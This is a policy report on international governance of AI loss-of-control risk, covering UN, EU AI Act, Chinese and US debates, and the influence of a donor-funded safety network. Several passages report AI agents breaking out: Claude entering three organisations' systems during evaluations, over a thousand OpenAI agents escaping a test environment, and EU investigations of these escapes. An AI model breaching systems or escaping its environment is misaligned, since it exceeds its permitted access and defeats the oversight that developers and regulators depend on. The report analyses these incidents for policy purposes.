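The European Union went furthest of the three. Under its AI Act, companies must assess whether people could lose control of their most capable models, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, neither of which has power over companies. Chinese officials and state media warned increasingly strongly about loss of control, often while asking for a larger Chinese role in governing AI.

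### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Britain used its July 2023 presidency of the Security Council to hold the council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview of the meeting, lists it among the presidency's signature events. Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the 15 members. The transcript, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that the three differed in how they spoke about human survival.

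Zeng gave the strongest warning, telling the council that both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he said, nobody had found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and a system that did so would not know what death was. In the long term, people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades. He did not explain how manipulating people would lead to extinction. He said this was his personal view, so it did not commit the Chinese government.

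Guterres said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that failing to act would neglect a duty to present and future generations. He welcomed calls for a new UN body, which he said could be modelled on the international agencies for atomic energy or civil aviation, or on the UN's scientific panel on climate change. These bodies have very different powers, since the atomic agency inspects nuclear sites while the climate panel only assesses research. Guterres also said AI would be harder to police than uranium because powerful models were already public, copies could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field.

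Clark spoke about misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and about systems that behave in ways their developers did not foresee. He did not mention extinction, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement seven weeks earlier. He also warned that a few companies were gaining great political influence by selling what amounted to a new kind of labour. He mainly asked for reliable tests, because without them governments had to depend on what the companies told them.

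The members disagreed about whether the subject belonged in the council at all.

| Country | Position on 18 July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Mozambique | Governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerges that AI poses an existential risk |
| Ecuador | The challenge is to make AI "serve us rather than destroy us"; wanted legally binding rules |
| China | Humanity must be able to "press the pause button"; opposed exclusive clubs of rich countries |
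| United States | Worried about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and repression; promoted its declaration on military AI |
| Brazil | Too early to treat AI mainly as a security matter; preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat |
| Russia | Called the supposed link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial"; opposed any supranational oversight body |

Whether Mozambique's position is a reasonable compromise depends on what counts as credible evidence and when it arrives. A treaty can take years to negotiate, so governments that waited for a serious loss of control might start much too late. Russia's objection mattered more in practice because Russia can veto the council's resolutions. The meeting ended without a decision.

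### What the UN built

The work then moved to the General Assembly, largely as Brazil had wanted. In September 2024 Guterres endorsed the recommendations of an advisory body he had convened (*Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). The body proposed a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small UN office for AI, but no inspectorate. Governments backed the panel and the dialogue that month in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

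The panel has 40 experts, according to Caixin Global's *Humanity’s Fate Can’t Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025). Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 listed "superintelligence" that could become difficult to control as a risk, alongside misinformation, discrimination, privacy violations and cyberattacks. The UN had therefore followed the model of the climate panel, the weakest of those Guterres mentioned in 2023. The UN now has experts assigned to study the risk, but they can't require companies to disclose anything to them.

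At a conference in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for outside oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

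Independent oversight would be a real advance on a panel, but so far Guterres has only asked for it. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to get governments to agree. The United States seems unlikely to do so. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* notes that in September President Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

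### What the EU means by "systemic risk"

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, European Commission president von der Leyen (2023) read the European Parliament the Center for AI Safety's full one-sentence statement on extinction. Her proposals were much milder than the quotation. She asked Parliament to pass the AI Act quickly, called for minimum global standards and a global panel on AI like the one on climate, and offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train AI models.

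The statement on extinction did not cause the AI Act, because she had promised AI legislation before she took office in 2019. But the final act does cover loss of control, as one example of what it calls "systemic risk". European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definitions, which work in three steps:

1. The model must be general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of different tasks. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market do not count.
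2. It must have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves.
3. The risk must come specifically from those capabilities and must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

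A model that reliably helps people make a virus could pose a systemic risk, as could a hidden flaw in a model that thousands of hospitals use, but a chatbot that gives one customer the wrong train time does not.

The European law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Sayssa 2025, *Systemic risk*). That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Under the assumptions Clark used to explain the American threshold, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the European threshold in about two weeks, at a cost of roughly $7 million.

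In the act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists examples of systemic risk: weapons, cyberattacks, bias, disinformation, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments had signed while the EU was still negotiating the act. The drafters probably took it from there and used it to help explain a binding law.

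The act's preamble describes a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", a very large disaster but far short of human extinction, which it does not mention. The definition of systemic risk covers extinction, since that would harm society as a whole, but it also covers discriminatory content. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category and so builds the uncertainty into the law.

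The code of practice of July 2025 made the category more specific. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and keep reducing it until it is. The underlying duties are mandatory even for companies that choose not to sign the code.

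Early drafts also put infringement of fundamental rights on the main list, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In the final version, companies are still expected to look for such risks, but these are not among the four on the main list. Civil society groups in Britain had complained that ministers put extreme risks ahead of present harms, and the European code sets similar priorities.

### The Commission's first cases

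Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other institution described so far in this report has such strong powers over the most capable models.

That summer, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security evaluations. A testing partner had given Claude real internet access by mistake, and some of the break-ins exploited weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

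In October the Commission's AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they secured and monitored their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, told the Commission's scientific advisers that such incidents were losses of control, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' answers.

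The research exemption may be the law's biggest weakness here. Some lawyers think the act does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a company for an escape but could do little beforehand to prevent one. That may be enough for the Hugging Face incident, since people regained control, but it would be useless against the permanent loss of control that Carlsmith described.

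Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then demand precautions before anything goes wrong. The companies may well challenge this interpretation in court, and Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Chinese scientists and Chinese officials

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in July 2023 that governments had to stop AI from running away "like a wild horse". Three months later China published its Global AI Governance Initiative. The foreign ministry's text, which Fudan University dates to 20 October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also supports talks at the UN on an international body for AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' technology. The United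 States had tightened its controls on chip exports the same week.

Scientists went into more detail than diplomats. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, among others, at Ditchley Park in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

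These meetings show that concern about loss of control extends beyond the West, but the scientists could not commit their governments to anything. In Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton repeated his warning about human survival. Dong (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, recalls in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely. Dong thought that this "apparent consensus masks a profound paradox in AI governance".

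Official and state-run Chinese publications gradually took up the scientists' language. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that listed AI seizing control from humans among possible future risks. In February 2026 *Superintelligence development*, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, argued that it was "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible situation.

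The strongest statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not intend, and that this could even threaten human survival. Bostrom and Carlsmith made the same argument at greater length.

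It is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The journal's website reprinted it on 27 November in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), but only as part of a longer extract. In the parts of President Xi's July speech that Qing quoted, Xi asked for AI to be safe and controllable and did not mention survival.

### Concern, positioning or both?

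China's warnings about AI can easily be read as diplomatic positioning. Qing condemned unilateral export controls and "small circles" of countries that bypass the UN, and praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in Shanghai that year. In the newspaper commentary *用善治引领“智能向善”* ("Leading AI towards good through good governance"), Li and Zhu (2026) wrote that AI must always stay under human control and that China should show influence and leadership in governing it. Warnings about a shared danger make American chip controls look selfish, and may also help to slow American companies that are ahead of Chinese ones.

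Chinese officials might want this, according to RAND, because analysts in China believe that the United States is determined to hold back their country's technology. But people who believe that can also fear AI, and they can complain about export controls without mentioning human survival. Qing was also writing in Chinese for party members, which is an unlikely way to influence foreign governments. The essay's readers include officials who may one day regulate Chinese laboratories.

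China probably had both motives, as Britain did when Sunak worried about AI and also wanted his country to lead the world on AI safety. Chinese warnings would be more convincing if they came with proposals that required China to give something up. Qing wanted countries to begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because a broad agreement was out of reach for now. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, called for much more in a 2026 editorial, including outside safety audits before release and a binding US–China agreement to contain AI models that improve themselves.

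Qing called for red lines and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies, but did not say where the lines should be. Qing also asked governments to leave industry room to experiment and to let each country choose its own form of regulation, neither of which would stop a Chinese company from training a system it could not control.

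## Did a small, well-funded network have undue influence?

Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded influenced which AI risks officials in Washington studied, and they disclosed more about their funding than about the advice they gave. There is much less evidence that the resulting rules favoured AI companies, or that concern about extinction pushed present harms off the agenda. The network also does not fully explain the surge of attention in 2023, since Open Philanthropy had funded this work for years before ChatGPT appeared, with modest results.

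### What the critics said

The best-known version of the charge is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would act once on AI and then stop paying attention. The strongest form of the argument is that if most of the specialists available when Congress acts owe their jobs to one donor and share its worries, they will shape the one law it passes, even if they all give honest advice and nobody takes a bribe.

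Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the network was far better organised than the people who worried about bias, misinformation and privacy. Those critics were only starting to build their own network. That September the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups had held a civil rights briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

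Republicans later made the same charge. In a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz asked how federal agencies had met all the 180-day deadlines in Biden's executive order after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He suspected that staff on loan from outside groups had done the work. In March 2026 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, pointed out in a post that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026) says the post got nearly 60 million views. By September he was calling groups linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

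These critics want different things. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted stronger rules on present harms, while Cruz objected to those rules too. He also investigated a privacy nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, over its support for Biden's order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. His letters cite Politico for much of their evidence, so they do little to confirm its reporting.

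### Did one funder pay for much of the expertise?

According to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. CSET got almost all its money from the foundation, and RAND and CNAS also received grants. The $330 million also covered technical research, so it was not a lobbying budget.

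Some of the new think tanks had other backers. Eric Gastfriend said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. But Gastfriend had co-founded Harvard's effective altruism student group, and the institute's founder, Daniel Colson, had helped run a project that set up such groups. Looking only at funding therefore understates how closely the people were connected, though their connections don't mean that Open Philanthropy directed them all.

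The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in Congress and federal agencies, shows how hard it is to work out one donor's share of a group's funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Nearly $12 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Almost $18 million came through charities that mostly manage donor-advised funds, which let a donor hand over money and later recommend who should get it. The filings name these charities but not the donors who used them, so Moskovitz and Tuna may have supplied anything from about 40% of the listed money to nearly all of it.

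According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, though that total covered every issue they lobbied on. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, argued that government needs its own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. Without a Horizon fellow, a senator's office in 2023 might have had to rely on a company's lobbyist. This is a good argument for having fellows, but a shortage of experts also gives more power to whoever supplies them.

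RAND and CSET told Politico that donors did not control their work, and CSET added that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms. CNAS said only that it took money from many sources for purposes that fitted its mission. Open Philanthropy was not the only donor to help fill government posts. Cruz cited earlier reporting that Eric Schmidt's money had helped place associates in the White House science office, which was then working on discrimination by algorithms. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was copying Schmidt's methods.

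The documents show that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of several institutions that officials relied on. To prove that it paid for most of the available expertise, someone would have to list the people who advised Congress and the White House on AI in 2023 and find out who paid each of them.

### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that analysts could discuss AI's catastrophic risks and its other effects at the same time. Analysts can, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which has much less time for the subject.

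Little that Washington did in 2023 and 2024 shows that existential risk displaced other concerns about AI. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models, and only one of the nine Senate forums was about doomsday scenarios. By the time Biden left office, Congress had passed neither a licensing law for advanced AI nor a general law against algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers may have spent time on extinction risk that they would otherwise have spent on a discrimination law, but nothing in the record shows that such a law was close to passing.

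The Trump administration's March 2026 framework for AI legislation is a rough test of whether concern about extinction was the main thing keeping bias off the agenda. The framework leaves out bias, transparency and environmental effects, and covers data privacy only for children, as Smith (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*. If that concern had been the main obstacle, an administration that dismissed it might have been expected to do more about bias, but this one did less. However, Trump's advisers objected to rules on bias for reasons of their own, so the framework is weak evidence of what Congress would have done in 2023. The critics have a better case in Britain, where present harms got less money and less of the prime minister's attention.

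Comparing Senate offices would be more informative. If Horizon's fellows diverted attention from bias and privacy, offices that received a fellow should have done less on those issues afterwards than similar offices without one. The comparison would have to account for senators who asked for a fellow because they were already worried about catastrophic risk.

### Did the rules favour companies with ties to the donor?

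Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-member board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

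Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the Horizon fellowships a conflict of interest. He thought that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which the funder's backers might gain. Such a conflict can exist even if no fellow has behaved badly. Applied strictly, his first restriction would stop a foundation with views on AI from paying for any AI fellow. The restriction on drafting laws is easier to defend, and it covers Open Philanthropy because its main donor owned part of Anthropic.

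Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. The foundation had received no shares for its grant to OpenAI, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his investment in Anthropic. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

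These ties might have mattered most on licensing policy. Raji thought licensing would entrench the leading companies because few others could meet the requirements. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller competitors, which would not need a licence.

Both can be right, because they had different competitors in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence costs $10 million and applies only to models that cost at least $100 million to train.

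- A start-up training a $5 million model pays nothing, as Levine said.
- A newcomer that wants to train its first $100 million model has to raise 10% more before it has sold anything.
- An established company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the licence.

Such a licensing law would therefore protect the leading developers from anyone trying to join them, without affecting small developers. But Congress never passed one, and Trump's June 2026 order forbids agencies from creating a licensing system. Biden's order only required reports, which would have taken far too little work to keep a competitor out.

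Controls on chip exports to China took effect, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep them. The controls also helped other American AI developers, so they are a poor example of a favour to one company. The *Washington Examiner*, which is critical of the network, accepted that an official's having worked at CSET does not show that CSET's donors dictated the official's views.

Ties to companies could also have discouraged the network from asking for some policies. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* relayed a claim by the campaigner Holly Elmore. She had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they might lose influence with AI companies. The claim is second-hand, but if it is true, the companies benefited in a way that comparing rules would not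 reveal.

### Was the public told?

The public could find out about much of the money. Open Philanthropy published a page on each of the two gifts that made up Cruz's figure of $16 million, saying that Matheny would decide how to spend them. Horizon named its fellows on its website. Politico largely traced the network from pages like these.

But someone who met a Horizon fellow in a Senate office might not have known that Moskovitz and Tuna's money funded the salary. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide that. He compared it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, paying for congressional foreign policy experts through a separate foundation. When Politico asked, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since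 its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

The advice was much less public than the money. Jeff Alstott asked people to keep his licensing proposal off the internet, and the public has not seen the text RAND gave the White House. Agencies also do not have to tell the government's personnel office about staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Cruz was right to call this a gap in oversight, although such loans are routine at some agencies. The National Science Foundation alone had asked for money to help support 1,630 of them.

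Cruz's other complaint about disclosure was weaker. In November 2024 he asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024). The registration law covers groups that act for a foreign principal or are largely financed by one. Cruz showed that the centre was based in Britain, lobbied in Washington and collaborated with Britain's AI Safety Institute, but this doesn't show that a foreign government directed or paid for its American work.

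### The study of AI safety as a community

The main academic study of the network is by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They asked how people who worry about existential risk from AI became a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They examined four of its activities:

1. Web forums and career advice, which bring people in.
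2. Forecasting, which produces estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
3. Research papers on AI safety.
4. Prize competitions, which pay people to work on the community's questions.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce one another. A student might join a university club, read the forums, take a job at an AI company and then write papers that other members discuss. Members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how moral convictions and factual claims become fused, which makes the claims harder for outsiders to judge.

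This supports Raji's description of a cohesive network, but it does not measure the network's effect on any law or official. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth. People who study AI's present harms have their own forums, donors and moral convictions, but Ahmed and colleagues do not show how similarly they work.

Later work gives some reason to worry about how well the community checks its claims. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding, but this result would be unlikely if more than about a quarter of such papers had been independently checked. Officials who used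 this research in 2023 were therefore often relying on the researchers' own word that their claims were correct.

### What else explains the attention of 2023?

The network had rivals as an explanation, and each accounts for a different part of what happened.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded network | Why advisers and detailed proposals were ready | Why officials had done so little before 2023 |
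| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The timing | Why some governments worried about extinction and not only about jobs or cheating |
| Warnings from scientists | Why the fear became respectable | Why officials listened to Hinton and Bengio more than to LeCun, who called it preposterous |
| Company lobbying | Why voluntary promises came before laws | Why companies disagreed about licensing |
| Rivalry with China | Export controls and military interest | Why Britain invited China to its summit |

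These explanations overlap. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Hinton and Bengio had their own reasons for signing, but Open Philanthropy's money helped pay for the organisation that gave them and the company heads a statement to sign.

The network and ChatGPT were probably both necessary for governments to take up existential risk from AI. Belfield thought experts needed urgency, among other conditions, to persuade governments. ChatGPT created that urgency, and years of grants had helped with the other conditions, such as access to officials.

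One way to separate the explanations is to look at a country where the network was weak, such as China. In October 2023, the month Biden signed his order, Chinese authorities published a draft on the safety of AI models. Matsakis reports that companies were to take 4,000 random samples from each training database and blacklist any database in which more than 5% of the samples were illegal or "negative". This suggests that ChatGPT made governments everywhere pay attention to AI, and that the network helped decide which dangers mattered in Washington and London. But China was not a clean comparison, because by then its diplomats were already talking about runaway AI and its scientists were meeting Bengio and Russell.

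A better test came in 2026, when the Trump administration, which had rejected Biden's approach to AI safety, began to consider government oversight of new models. Fortune (2026) and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* both attribute the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Evidently, events can lead even a government that distrusts the network to consider oversight. But Mythos raised fears of cyberattacks rather than extinction. The companies also still had a say, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all briefed on the plans, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*.

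*INVESTIGATION*, published in October 2026 by the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argued instead that effective altruists had used that summer's incidents to campaign for a slowdown. It traced the organisers' former jobs, donations and forum accounts. Those links are evidence that the campaigners knew one another and shared a cause, but they don't make the campaign improper, and OpenAI itself had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that started the campaign.

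Some of the movement's supporters also give it a great deal of credit. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference that October, said nobody would take the issue very seriously without the movement's pioneers (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Critics and supporters both have reasons to exaggerate what the network achieved. Emails and meeting records from early 2023 would be better evidence, because they could show whether officials sought advice after ChatGPT or advisers brought them a plan.

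### Was the concern premature?

In 2023 Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Some of those concerns look much less speculative now. Mythos can find and exploit serious software flaws, and according to The Stanford Review, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents took part in escaping their test environment in July 2026. Preparing for misuse and temporary loss of control in 2023 was therefore reasonable, especially since governments need years to hire people who can test models.

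No incident so far shows that an AI system could permanently disempower humanity, and people regained control after the Hugging Face break-in. Public opinion doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but most of them have no special knowledge of the subject.

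Being right about the risk would not make the network's influence proper. A donor who conceals a role in writing policy misleads the public even if the policy turns out well, but it is not improper to argue openly for a policy that proves mistaken. Being right would also not answer Raji's objection, because an algorithm that unfairly refused someone a loan in 2023 did harm regardless of what later models could do.

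Finding out who paid for a warning does not show that it is false. In September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax, while his officials attacked effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that Alan Turing had warned about the danger in the 1950s, about half a century before effective altruism existed.
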